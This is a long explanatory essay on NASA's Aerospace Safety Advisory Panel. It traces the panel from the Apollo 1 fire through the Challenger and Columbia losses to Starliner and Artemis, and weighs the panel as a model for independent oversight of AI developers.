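# NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel as a model for independent AI safety oversight

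## The Apollo 1 fire and the law that created the panel

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is a group of up to nine experts in safety, management and engineering who advise NASA on the hazards of its work. Congress created it in August 1967, seven months after a fire killed the three-man crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. Its members may inspect, question and recommend, but they have no legal power to stop a launch. They advise the head of NASA, the Administrator, who also appoints them.

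In 1967, Congress had to find a way to get independent judgment on a dangerous technology that few people outside NASA understood. People who want outside safety boards for the companies that build advanced AI face a similar problem. The panel is one answer, and it is old enough for anyone to check how it turned out.

### The fire

On the evening of January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee sat in their sealed spacecraft on a launch pad at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, rehearsing a flight planned for the next month and officially designated Apollo 204. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, describes what followed. At about 6:31 the crew reported a fire. Within 15 seconds the pressure had burst the cabin, and within about 25 the fire had used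 up the oxygen. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut, and removing it took at least 90 seconds even in normal conditions. The ground crew needed almost five minutes to get it off, too late to revive the three men, who had died of asphyxiation. The first firefighters arrived about four minutes after the hatch was removed.

Neither NASA nor North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft, had classified the test as hazardous, so no rescue team stood by. NASA knew of the danger, having commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins, but officials believed they had eliminated every ignition source. Investigators later concluded that an electrical arc near the cabin floor was the most likely cause. The senators could explain the mistake only as complacency after years of success with pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini, NASA's two earlier crewed programs.

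Kurt Debus, the director of Kennedy Space Center, gave a House committee a similar account, according to Apollo Explorer's copy of the NASA history *Moonport*. He testified that his staff had considered a fire possible but had no idea how fast one would spread. Outside review seems well suited to this kind of error, because everyone inside the program, including the astronauts, shared the mistaken assumption.

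NASA Administrator James Webb named a review board on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members came from NASA, and the other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. Webb reasoned that only people who knew Apollo thoroughly could work out what had happened. The Senate committee accepted the investigation as objective, citing the board's sharp criticism of NASA. But Senator Charles Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld questioned the lack of investigators from outside government, and other members of Congress asked why the board had not examined whether weak management had let conditions get so bad.

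### The Phillips Report

In late 1965, Major General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, led a team that reviewed North American's operations because the company was having trouble with schedule, cost and performance. The team gave its findings to the company's management on December 19, 1965, more than a year before the fire, but Congress heard nothing about them.

When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the Phillips report at a hearing on February 27, 1967, NASA officials replied that they knew of no unusual report by that name. Congress then obtained the text from an unofficial source, and by May 9 the same officials were describing the review as an extraordinary effort. After Congress had the text, some officials maintained that it was only a set of notes. Mondale answered that it was titled "NASA Review Team Report" and used the word "report" at least ten times.

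Whether the contractor's failings had anything to do with the fire is less clear than later accounts suggest. NASA's witnesses testified that the failings played no part. *Moonport* says the committee "finally had to agree," but the committee's own report gives this conclusion only as a summary of what the witnesses had told it. In additional views printed with the report, Percy and Senator Edward Brooke pointed out that nobody had identified the exact ignition source and that the Apollo 1 spacecraft was on the production line while Phillips's team was inspecting the plant, but they did not claim a causal link.

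The committee as a whole made the narrower complaint that NASA should have informed it. Brooke and Percy wanted NASA to be required to report promptly in specific circumstances, such as when a major contract was heading for a 15 percent overrun or when a contractor's problems called for an exceptional review like Phillips's. Mondale thought NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details and starving it for policy and management information".

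### Section 6

Congress had already created the panel by law when the committee published these views in January 1968. On June 28, 1967, the House voted 239 to 157 to send NASA's annual authorization bill back to committee with instructions to add a safety panel (Voteview, 1967). The bill became law on August 21 as the National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, 1968. The year in the title is the fiscal year the act covered.

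Section 6 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-67* (1967) creates the panel in a single paragraph. The rest of the act authorizes $4.87 billion of spending. The NASA Administrator appoints up to nine members for six-year terms, and no more than four may be NASA officers or employees. The members choose the chairman. All members receive expenses, and those from outside the federal government also receive $100 for each day of work. Congress set no qualifications for membership and no rule on how the Administrator could remove a member.

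The law requires the panel to review "safety studies and operations plans referred to it" and report on them. The panel must also advise the Administrator on the hazards of facilities and proposed operations and on the adequacy of safety standards, and do whatever else the Administrator requests. It reviews a particular study or flight plan only if someone sends it over. The duty to advise on hazards has no such condition, so members could raise a danger that nobody had asked them about, provided they knew about it.

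Much is missing from the paragraph:

- The panel has no veto. It cannot halt or delay anything.
- It has no power to compel NASA or a contractor to hand over documents.
- NASA has no duty to reply to the panel's advice or to explain why it rejects a recommendation.
- The panel has no direct line to Congress. The Administrator is the only named recipient of its advice.

Nor did Congress provide a staff, a budget or an annual report.

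The panel's lack of a line to Congress is odd after the Phillips affair, especially since the same act required NASA to notify Congress of other matters. NASA could not spend research money on any major facility costing more than $250,000 until the Administrator had notified the leaders of both chambers and the two space committees. The act required no such notice when the safety panel issued a warning. In its 1968 report, the Senate committee urged NASA to use the panel and, separately, to keep Congress informed of significant problems. Congress had designed the panel to counter complacency among insiders, but it relied on requests like this one to keep itself informed.

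### How the panel works

NASA filled some of the gaps itself. In *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* (1967), a management instruction dated December 7, NASA's Administrator promised the panel all the information it required about NASA and its contractors, through reports and site visits. The instruction also provided for a full-time staff, at least two meetings a year and an annual report to the Administrator. Members were to examine how NASA managed safety: who held authority, whether safety work continued through a change of managers during a long project, and whether the lessons of an accident reached other people who needed them.

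A week later, three safety specialists, one each from NASA, Boeing and McDonnell-Douglas, advised the panel on how to begin. In *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Implementation Recommendations*, Farish, Harris and Reeb (1967) told the panel to start with the office in charge of human spaceflight. They supplied pages of questions to ask, including whether safety staff had to approve engineering changes that affected safety and how those staff took part in go/no-go decisions. They wanted members to judge a safety program by the hazards it found and corrected, not by the number of documents it produced. They also insisted that the panel be as free as possible from external influence. This principle is sound, though slightly awkward coming from them because two of the three worked for aerospace contractors.

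The panel works in much the same way today. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* describes the fact-finding sessions that members hold each year at NASA, its centers and its contractors' sites. Members examine a few hardware and software areas closely and assess the judgments of other review groups, giving priority to human spaceflight. The panel has issued annual reports since 1971, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports* (2014). NASA has at times answered in detail, though Section 6 did not require it to. After the panel's 1987 report, NASA sent the chairman, Joseph Sutter, a response to the findings and recommendations, and to items the panel still considered open from the previous round.

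The panel received an early special assignment after Apollo 13, when an oxygen tank failed on the way to the moon in April 1970 and the crew got home without landing. According to memos reprinted in NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970), the Administrator, Thomas Paine, and his deputy, George Low, again staffed the review board from inside government, mostly from NASA, but this time they also asked the panel for an independent report on the board's procedures and findings. The panel's chairman, Charles Harrington, became an observer on the board. He could attend its regular meetings or send another panel member, and he was entitled to hear progress reports from the board's chairman. The board had to submit its procedures to the panel for comment. The panel's report was due within ten days of the board's final report, which the board delivered on June 15.

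Nobody had performed that role in the Apollo 1 investigation, so this was a gain. The Administrator chose the subject, set the deadline and asked for the answer, as Section 6 provided. In a separate memo, Paine and Low told the head of human spaceflight that neither review relieved him of full responsibility for the program.

The panel also works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which governs the committees that advise federal agencies. The Act requires advance notice of meetings and opens most of them to the public. NASA posted notice of a 90-minute session on August 31, 2026, for example. NASA's current *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* provides for about four full meetings a year and for public access to the panel's records, subject to the freedom of information law. But it also gives NASA control of the timetable, because a NASA employee appointed by the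 Administrator calls and adjourns every meeting and approves the agenda. Members can still gather facts individually or in small groups between meetings.

### Four kinds of independence

The independence of a body like this depends on who picks and removes its members, who pays for its work, whether it can get information without the agency's permission, and whether it can tell others what it finds. The 1968 act secured some independence in appointments but very little in funding, information or publication.

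Members serve six-year terms, longer than a president's four, and choose their own chairman. But the official who receives their advice appoints all of them. The law also capped NASA employees at four but set a maximum of nine members and no minimum, so NASA employees could have formed a majority on a panel of seven. In its December instruction, NASA ruled out such a majority and staggered the first terms so that a third of the seats would open every two years.

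Congress guaranteed the members' fees and expenses but not a budget for the panel, so its staff and operating money came from NASA. Under an older version of NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the agency's safety office provided both, and the head of that office sat on the panel without a vote. That charter put the annual cost at $555,000; the current figure is $700,000, which covers up to two NASA employees. The 1967 instruction placed the staff under the chairman's direction, which helps the panel's independence, but they remained NASA employees.

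The Phillips Report is a good test of independence of information. Under Section 6 alone, the panel could have been sure of seeing such a document only if somebody at NASA had chosen to refer it. The instruction also promised access, but members had to arrange site visits through the Administrator, and an agency instruction is easier to change than a statute. The terms did loosen. In the older charter, "all information required" had become "information necessary", and the minimum number of meetings had fallen from two a year to one.

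Congress neither required the panel to publish its findings nor forbade it to. In practice, the panel's reports were shared with permission. When Senate staff wanted the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* for 1978 before the panel testified to a subcommittee, the cover note was a request for approval to send copies through NASA's own legislative affairs office. Congress could call the panel's members as witnesses but had no statutory right to their reports. It gave itself that right only after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when it amended the section to have the panel advise Congress as well as the Administrator and send its annual report to both. OpenJurist's *42 USC 2477* reproduces the amended section.

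## The panel's warnings and the losses of Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart during reentry on February 1, 2003. The panel had been reviewing the shuttle since 1971, ten years before it first flew, so the two accidents are a fair test of what outside experts can do when they have access to a program but can't veto its decisions.

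### Four years of warnings about pace

In its annual reports before Challenger, the panel worried repeatedly about the pace of NASA's planned shuttle flights. In its *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1983), which covers 1982, the panel wrote that the "pressure of schedules" seemed to have relaxed the rigor with which NASA certified changes to the shuttle. It wanted an independent office inside NASA, perhaps the Chief Engineer's, to set the standards. The Chief Engineer's office began work on a policy, which pleased the panel. But only two of the Chief Engineer's 20 staff worked on shuttle reliability and quality, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. One spent 25 percent of his time on this work and the other 10 percent.

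NASA responded to each of the 1982 recommendations, and panel members reviewed the responses in their *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1983* (1984). They found a "continuing strong bias" toward spending limited funds on performance, with reliability a lower priority.

The panel's *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1984* (1985) listed "complacency bred of repetition" among the hazards NASA had to guard against. The shuttle had officially become "operational" in late 1982, after only four test flights. The panel told NASA to stop advertising it that way, at least in the airline sense of the word, and did not expect routine flights for another five to ten years.

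The last of these reports, the panel's *Annual Report Covering Calendar Year 1985* (1986), contains findings that members completed just before Challenger's launch. NASA wanted to reach 24 launches a year, but the panel called the predicted launch rates very optimistic because of problems with the main engines, the shortage of spare parts and the amount of modification work. It thought 12 to 15 flights a year would be difficult but attainable over the next two or three years. NASA flew nine in 1985, so even the rate the panel considered attainable was higher than the rate NASA was flying at when it lost Challenger.

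Some of the panel's other advice was hard to reconcile with these warnings. Its members had attended most or all of the Flight Readiness Reviews, where NASA and its contractors certified a shuttle for launch. In 1983 the panel argued that the reviews took too much of senior managers' time and proposed leaving the decision to a single director of shuttle operations, who would consult the heads of the NASA centers. In its next report, the panel complained that NASA's mission reviews had changed little since the early flights.

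### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped the shuttle take off. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, which workers at Kennedy Space Center joined together. A pair of rubber O-rings at each of these "field joints" kept hot gas from escaping, but one joint failed on Challenger's last flight.

The panel did not raise the O-rings as a concern. In its report for 1982, it wrote that the boosters had performed within the predicted range, and the only fault it recorded was a recovery system failure in which NASA lost two spent boosters. On December 17, 1982, a month before the panel issued that report, NASA had listed the field joint as a Criticality 1 item, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA later told the panel that it had reviewed the 1,200 entries on its Critical Items List, and members hoped for a presentation on the subject in 1984.

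Members then concentrated on a different, lighter booster that NASA was developing, with a case of wound filament instead of steel. The panel warned in its 1984 report that the new case was too flexible and that its joints had play. In 1985, after a test case failed early, the panel told NASA not to fly the new boosters until engineers had settled doubts about their strength where the segments met. This warning about booster joints was specific and forceful, but the new boosters had never carried a crew.

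Meanwhile, the steel boosters were getting worse. The Rogers Commission counted one damaged field-joint O-ring in the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to Challenger's, the twenty-fifth, more than half had erosion or gas leakage at these joints. Nobody had assembled these figures at the time. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, told the commission that once someone did, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

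The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how competent engineers came to accept O-ring erosion in the shuttle's booster joints. The design did not allow for erosion, so the first case violated the specification. Engineers analyzed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it and flew again. After that, they took further erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted, and each safe landing seemed to justify accepting slightly more damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. The people involved do not consciously gamble, because each decision looks reasonable when they consider one flight at a time.

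The strongest warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle sat on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. Engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring and reached the second. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return. Similar cold came a year later, and on the eve of Challenger's launch the engineers who were worried about it had no test results to show.

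NASA's own leak tests may have caused some of the damage. Workers checked the seals by pumping gas into the joints, and NASA had doubled the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The Rogers Commission thought the higher pressure had probably blown holes in the protective putty, giving hot gas a path to the O-rings. But Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, recalled hearing at a readiness review in mid-1985 that the higher pressure would minimize or eliminate the erosion.

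### Why the panel did not see it

Lack of access does not explain the panel's silence. Its members and consultants held 54 fact-finding sessions in 1985. According to the activity list in the panel's 1985 report, the consultant Seymour Himmel visited Thiokol in Utah in July for an accident investigation, and a panel member discussed boosters at Marshall in December.

Himmel also attended the readiness review for mission 51-I in August 1985. A few months earlier, hot gas had eroded an O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint by 0.171 inches; engineers had expected at most 0.070. The damage led to a formal launch constraint on the next six flights, including 51-I. The Rogers Commission later found that Marshall had told neither the shuttle program's managers in Houston nor NASA headquarters about the constraint. A panel representative could therefore attend a headquarters review of the flight without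 learning of it.

There were other lapses. In 1983, NASA had stopped requiring the centers to report flight safety problems and trends to the program's managers, and none of Marshall's monthly problem lists for 1984 and 1985 went to them. Marshall's safety staff worked under the director who oversaw development of the hardware. The quality of the panel's advice was limited by what its members were told or thought to ask for, and they knew this. Shortly before the fifth shuttle flight, NASA had asked them to assess lithium batteries that it had already bought and perhaps loaded. They approved the batteries but asked for a way to hear about such hazards in time.

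### The Rogers Commission's judgment

The commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the design of the booster joints or their problems in flight. It concluded that the panel's efforts were "not sufficiently specific and immediate" to prevent the accident. It traced this partly to the members' choice in 1974 to look broadly at NASA's programs and management, which they wrote gave them more confidence than an inquiry limited to safety.

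Still, the Rogers Commission did not blame the panel. It said the members had provided a valuable service and thought nobody could expect a body with such a wide range of activities to find every problem. It wanted NASA to have a strong central safety authority and a separate working-level panel devoted to shuttle operations. NASA had once had a similar panel, a crew safety panel made up mostly of its own staff, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. But NASA had wanted it only for development and testing, and it disappeared in 1981.

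The criticism "not sufficiently specific" is right about the O-rings but too harsh for the panel's work in general. In 1982, members doubted that a new, lighter external fuel tank would resist buckling. They met NASA, the manufacturer and two outside specialists, and accepted the tank for the next flight. But they asked for a more demanding analysis before NASA flew it with the engines at 109 percent of rated thrust. When the panel reported, it understood that this work was under way. Members also criticized the shuttle's brakes year after year, and in December 1985 NASA agreed to buy better ones. So the panel's advice could influence NASA without a veto when members had a particular part and a technical argument, but they had neither on the O-rings.

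### The warnings before Columbia

NASA created a new safety office after Challenger. In a March 1987 correction, now bound with its 1985 report, the panel observed that the office seemed to be a staff function that defined roles, policies and requirements. That sounds weaker than the central authority the commission had wanted. NASA answered the panel's January 1986 report in detail, but its letters arrived between September 1986 and February 1987.

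In the 1990s the panel turned its attention to the effects of cost-cutting. In its covering letter of March 1994, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel told the Administrator, Daniel Goldin, that it had studied how demanding schedules and cost reductions affected launch preparation, and thanked him for considering its earlier advice carefully. Two years later, while NASA was cutting the workforce and moving shuttle operations to a single contractor, the White House asked for a review of shuttle safety. NASA gave the job to the panel, and Cowing (1996) reprinted the panel's summary in *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Review of Shuttle Program Risks*. The panel was therefore part of the debate over the cuts.

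The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gave its starkest warning in April 2002, when Richard Blomberg testified to a congressional subcommittee. His term had ended on March 31, but he spoke for the panel because he had chaired it while it prepared the findings. He praised the safety of shuttle operations but also voiced the panel's strongest safety concern in his 15 years with it. He explained that the two were compatible because the problem was NASA's short-term planning for shuttle improvements, aging infrastructure, replacements for experienced staff, and logistics. He did not name foam among these areas.

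### Foam

Pieces of insulating foam often came off the shuttle's external tank during launch. The design specifications did not permit this, but NASA had expected some damage to the orbiter's fragile heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted to replace them, so foam strikes seemed like a routine maintenance issue. Managers classed them as "in-family," meaning within the range of past experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw this as a repeat of what had happened with the O-rings.

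In October 2002, six months after Blomberg's testimony, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank had received formal anomaly status, but managers did not give it to this one. They set the deadline for a fix after the next flight, then moved it to after Columbia's. On Columbia's flight, foam hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after launch and damaged the heat shield, and hot gas entered the wing during reentry. NASA had never tested what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

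The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of Challenger. The agency had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended, but later managers undid them. Personnel cuts reduced oversight of contractors as NASA came to depend more on their engineering judgment. The board described a "perennially weakened" safety system that could not analyze problems critically or intervene, and so approved the risk assessments it received. It also found that people had trouble raising dissenting opinions to higher levels of the agency. *A Silent Safety Program*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, counts eight references in the board's report to a "silent safety program," a phrase the Rogers Commission had used as a chapter title 17 years earlier.

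These findings bear out much of what the panel had told NASA about budgets and staffing. But the board's report and members of Congress also criticized the panel, so the findings did not save it.

All nine members and two consultants resigned in September 2003, the month after the board published its report. Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* gives the explanations from NASA's news release. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel and reshape its charter and mission." Sean O'Keefe, the Administrator, said that the accident investigation had shown a need to strengthen many kinds of oversight within NASA, and that the original idea of the panel had to evolve. Neither cited a specific hazard that members had missed or a warning that NASA had ignored. According to NASA, the panel issued no annual report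 for 2003.

### Blind, vague or ignored

A safety panel can fail by missing a hazard altogether, by sensing a general danger without finding the fault that will cause the accident, or by giving a correct warning that nobody acts on. These failures need different remedies. Better information and more technical staff may help a panel that misses hazards, but they do little for one that management ignores.

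The panel missed the specific hazard that destroyed Challenger. It had arguably seen the general danger, since its members had written about schedule pressure, complacency and the belief that the shuttle was operational, all of which the Rogers Commission blamed. But warnings that broad would fit almost any shuttle accident. The panel had also reviewed the boosters repeatedly, but its concerns were about other problems. If NASA had followed every recommendation about boosters in the panel's 1985 report, it would have kept the new boosters on the ground and launched Challenger on the old ones. A veto would have made no difference, because the panel knew of no reason to use it.

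Before the Columbia accident, the panel saw a general danger but missed the specific danger from foam. Blomberg spoke strongly in April 2002, ten months before the accident, but he was asking for better long-term planning and thought well of NASA's operations at the time. Had NASA agreed to everything he asked for, Columbia would almost certainly still have flown the following January with the same foam on its tank. Evidence that the panel had pressed NASA about foam would change this conclusion, but such evidence seems unlikely to exist, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no paper trail of growing concern about foam like the one booster engineers had left before Challenger.

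In January 1985, the panel rightly told NASA that calling the shuttle "operational" was misleading, but NASA ignored the warning. The Rogers Commission then found that NASA had let its safety staff shrink, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less safety work. Two more review groups criticized the same attitude in 1990 and 1999, and the Columbia board found that it persisted in 2003. The panel had made its own message less clear by pressing for an airline-like operating organization and simpler readiness reviews, but NASA had heard the point from enough people to understand it. Even in this case, the power to stop a launch would have been a clumsy remedy, because much of the harm came from how NASA staffed and funded safety work between flights.

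## The rebuilt panel, from 2003 to Starliner and Artemis

NASA filled the seats left empty by the 2003 resignations, and Congress rewrote the panel's duties in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. The act required the panel to report to Congress and to advise on "management and culture related to safety," a subject missing from the original law. The panel's first report under the act had to evaluate NASA's safety culture, and every report until the shuttle retired also had to check NASA's compliance with the Columbia board's recommendations, according to the text on OpenJurist.

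Much of the panel's original design survived. Under the current statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the Administrator still appoints the members, and the rules on how many members there are, how long they serve and how many may work for NASA have not changed from the original law. The panel still has no veto, and the duties Congress added do not require NASA to follow its advice.

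The panel now gives public briefings on its quarterly reviews, which partly addresses the Rogers Commission's complaint that the panel's earlier work was not immediate enough. *On Day of Remembrance, NASA and Its Advisors Have Safety Top of Mind* describes a January 2022 meeting. Susan Helms, a retired Air Force general and former astronaut who later became the panel's chair, said that NASA managers gave differing accounts of their leaders' priorities, and asked for a written statement. Another member, Sandy Magnus, responded to NASA's decision to split its human spaceflight office in two by reading aloud from the Columbia board's chapter on organizational causes, but NASA had made that decision four months earlier.

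Advising Congress directly also lets panel members oppose an administration's plans in front of the legislators who fund them. In April 2010 the Obama administration wanted to drop Ares I, the rocket NASA was developing to replace the shuttle, and rely on commercial spacecraft. AIP's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's Observations on Key Issues* (2010) records that John Frost, speaking for the panel, told senators NASA should keep Ares I until an alternative proved at least as safe. The government dropped Ares I anyway, and SpaceX began carrying NASA astronauts in 2020.

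### How a recommendation opens and closes

Much of what members say in public is commentary. A formal recommendation has a number and a paper trail. For each one, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) prints the panel's finding, the recommendation, the reasons for it, NASA's response and whether it is open or closed. NASA can agree, agree in part or refuse. The panel decides when to close the item, and it may keep one open for years after NASA has agreed. These six show the range:

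| Opened | Subject | What happened | Status, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Rules for investigating accidents on commercial crew flights | NASA agreed in 2016, but NASA and Congress had not settled on a process | Open |
| 2019 | New spacesuits for the space station | NASA hired a contractor, which withdrew in 2024 | Open |
| 2020 | A lead agency for civil space traffic (addressed to Congress) | Congress funded an office in the Commerce Department | Closed in 2024 |
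| 2021 | A strategic vision covering at least 20 years | NASA agreed and started a planning effort called NASA 2040 | Open |
| 2021 | A NASA-wide "board of directors" | NASA accepted the aim but refused to create a new board | Open |
| 2022 | A plan to bring down the space station safely | NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for the job | Closed in 2024 |

The two closed items were the only ones the panel closed in 2024. One had been open for about two years and the other for about four. The open items in the table were between three and nine years old.

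A count of the recommendations NASA accepted would make the panel look more effective than it was. NASA agreed that the station needed new spacesuits, for example, but in June 2026 astronauts were still relying on equipment more than 40 years old. A count of closed recommendations is also an imperfect measure. The panel had worried about the station's descent since 2012. It closed one recommendation on the subject because an agreement seemed imminent, then had to open another when the partners ran into technical and operational problems. It closed the second because of a contract for a vehicle due to launch in mid-2029, but warned that the cost, over $1 billion including supporting launch infrastructure, could strain the station's budget.

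The 2015 recommendation is the most troubling. The panel wanted NASA to work out its accident procedures for commercial spacecraft "well before any actual flights." NASA and the panel exchanged letters about it until 2018. In 2024, NASA put two astronauts on a new commercial spacecraft and then had trouble deciding whether what happened to them counted as a mishap.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner was one of two spacecraft that NASA paid private companies to develop for trips to the space station. It first flew in December 2019, without a crew, and software errors spoiled the test. At a public meeting in February 2020, panel member Paul Hill described an error that Boeing had corrected during the flight. Left uncorrected, it could have caused a catastrophic failure as the spacecraft's two modules separated. The panel called for a broader look at how Boeing tested its software.

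Thrusters also failed on that flight and on a second uncrewed test in 2022. NASA accepted the risk of more thruster problems without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat around them, according to the investigation report described in The Space Review's *We failed them*. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station, and for a time Starliner could not move forward. They docked after recovering four of the thrusters. NASA sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

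Panel members watched NASA's deliberations during the summer of 2024 and were impressed. *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA's Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024) quotes Helms, by then the chair, telling a public meeting that NASA had shown "a healthy safety culture." In its 2024 report, the panel wrote that NASA had demanded proof that the return would be safe, rather than requiring dissenters to prove it unsafe.

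The investigators later heard a quite different account from the 66 people they interviewed, who ranged from senior managers to line engineers. Interviewees remembered yelling in meetings, and some felt that NASA had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One described making an opposing case as "pushing a rock uphill." The panel was right that crew safety dominated the discussion and that NASA made a sound final decision. But members who sat in on formal meetings misjudged how those meetings felt to the people who had to speak up in them. Confidential interviews seem to have been a better way to find this out. Attending meetings had also been insufficient in 1985, when a panel consultant sat in on a readiness review without learning about the O-ring constraint.

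The panel noticed some of the trouble. Before the flight, its members had asked NASA's leaders whether the contractor could end up making decisions about risk, and the leaders assured them that everyone understood who was responsible. In its 2024 report, the panel said responsibility had been unclear in practice. It also questioned how NASA came to waive a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module. One of the module's thrusters failed on the empty return flight, and losing the remaining one on that axis would have killed anyone aboard.

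By December 2025 the panel's tone had changed. Charlie Precourt, a member and former shuttle commander, criticized NASA for never declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was at the station. Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* quotes him as saying this left "risk ownership and the decision-making authority" unclear for too long. On February 19, 2026, Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, released the investigators' 312-page report and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. That category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage.

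The investigators' recommendation is enough to explain the decision without the panel, even though the panel's criticism came first. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* notes that NASA had chartered the investigation in February 2025, ten months before Precourt spoke. The investigators recommended the Type A classification themselves, partly so that the flight would enter NASA's mishap database, and Isaacman said he was accepting their recommendation. The panel may have affected the timing, because Isaacman's letter to staff that day mentioned that its members were about to brief Congress on their annual report. A draft from before December 2025 that already recommended Type A would show that the investigators did not take the idea from the panel's public criticism. Messages about that criticism among the people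 who made the decision would suggest that it influenced them.

The panel's formal recommendation, published the following week, was instead that NASA rewrite its procedures so that any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft would unambiguously require a prompt declaration, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A new rule in roughly those words would be better evidence of the panel's influence than the reclassification of a flight that had ended 17 months earlier.

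NASA has made some progress on the panel's older complaint about unclear authority. In June 2026, member Kent Rominger told a public meeting that NASA had clarified roles and responsibilities during missions, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). He presented this as part of the response to the investigators, who had reached similar conclusions. In September, NASA said Starliner should be ready to carry cargo by December but would not carry astronauts until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

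### Contracts, staff and money

The panel's 2025 report also criticized the contracts behind Starliner. NASA had bought the flights as a service, which limited what it could learn about a spacecraft still in development. The panel recommended contracts that would give NASA enough technical insight to manage the risks it was responsible for. According to NASA's news release, Isaacman replied that NASA was "already on the path" to change and that the report added urgency. He mentioned reconsidering what NASA should build and what it should buy, and moving contractors' jobs into the civil service. The investigators had also named the hands-off contract as a root cause, so the panel was again one of several critics.

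The panel's warnings about money have had less visible effect. The report projected that NASA's workforce would fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, and said budget cuts had pushed the space station "to the brink of safe operations." NASA cannot fix this alone, which is a good reason for the panel to report to Congress as well. In *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2025 Annual Report*, Brian Babin, the chairman of the House science committee, thanked the panel and called for stronger accountability. Four months after the report, Helms was still warning that the station's safety margin had shrunk "to an alarming level."

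### Artemis III

Artemis is NASA's program to return astronauts to the moon. Until February 2026, NASA planned for the third mission, Artemis III, to land the first crew using a version of SpaceX's Starship. The spacecraft is so large that it must refuel in space from a series of other launches before it can go to the moon.

The panel's main objection, which it made in its 2023 report, was that NASA was attempting too many things for the first time on one flight. The crew would use a new lander and new spacesuits, dock two spacecraft in lunar orbit and land near the moon's south pole, where nobody has landed. In its 2024 report, the panel called the mission "oversubscribed" and urged NASA to spread the objectives over several flights, as Apollo had done. The 2025 report, issued on February 25, 2026, concluded that NASA could not fly the mission as planned with appropriate safety margins.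 *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* quotes the panel's view that getting Starship ready within a few years was "probably not achievable." The panel formally recommended that NASA re-examine the mission's objectives and the design of the system.

Two days later, NASA announced that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit and practice docking with test versions of the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers, and that the landing would move to Artemis IV.

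According to SpaceQ, Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence because NASA had been discussing the changes for some time. He is probably right that the report itself didn't prompt them, since two days is too short a time to redesign a moon mission. But the panel had been making the same argument for years, in print and in meetings with the people running Artemis, so NASA's internal discussions could have drawn on its advice.

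The lander's delays are a strong alternative explanation for the change. When NASA hired SpaceX in 2021, it was aiming to launch Artemis III in 2024. By early 2026 the date had slipped to 2028, and Starship had not yet reached orbit. Even without the panel's advice, NASA would have had good reason to give Artemis III a different mission. The delays were probably the main reason for the change, and the panel added a safety argument for what the schedule was already forcing. NASA's planning documents could settle this if they showed when the Earth-orbit option first appeared, who proposed it, and whether they cited risk or delay.

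### Artemis IV

The panel welcomed the change, but many of the firsts moved to the next mission. On October 22, 2026, its members said they would soon open a recommendation that NASA re-examine the objectives of Artemis IV and possibly the design of the system. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports their reasons. Nobody has yet shown that spacecraft can transfer these supercold propellants in orbit, and SpaceX plans its first demonstration for early 2027. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and does not require the lander to return to lunar orbit before astronauts depend on it to do so. NASA wants to land in 2028, before President Trump leaves office and before China lands a crew.

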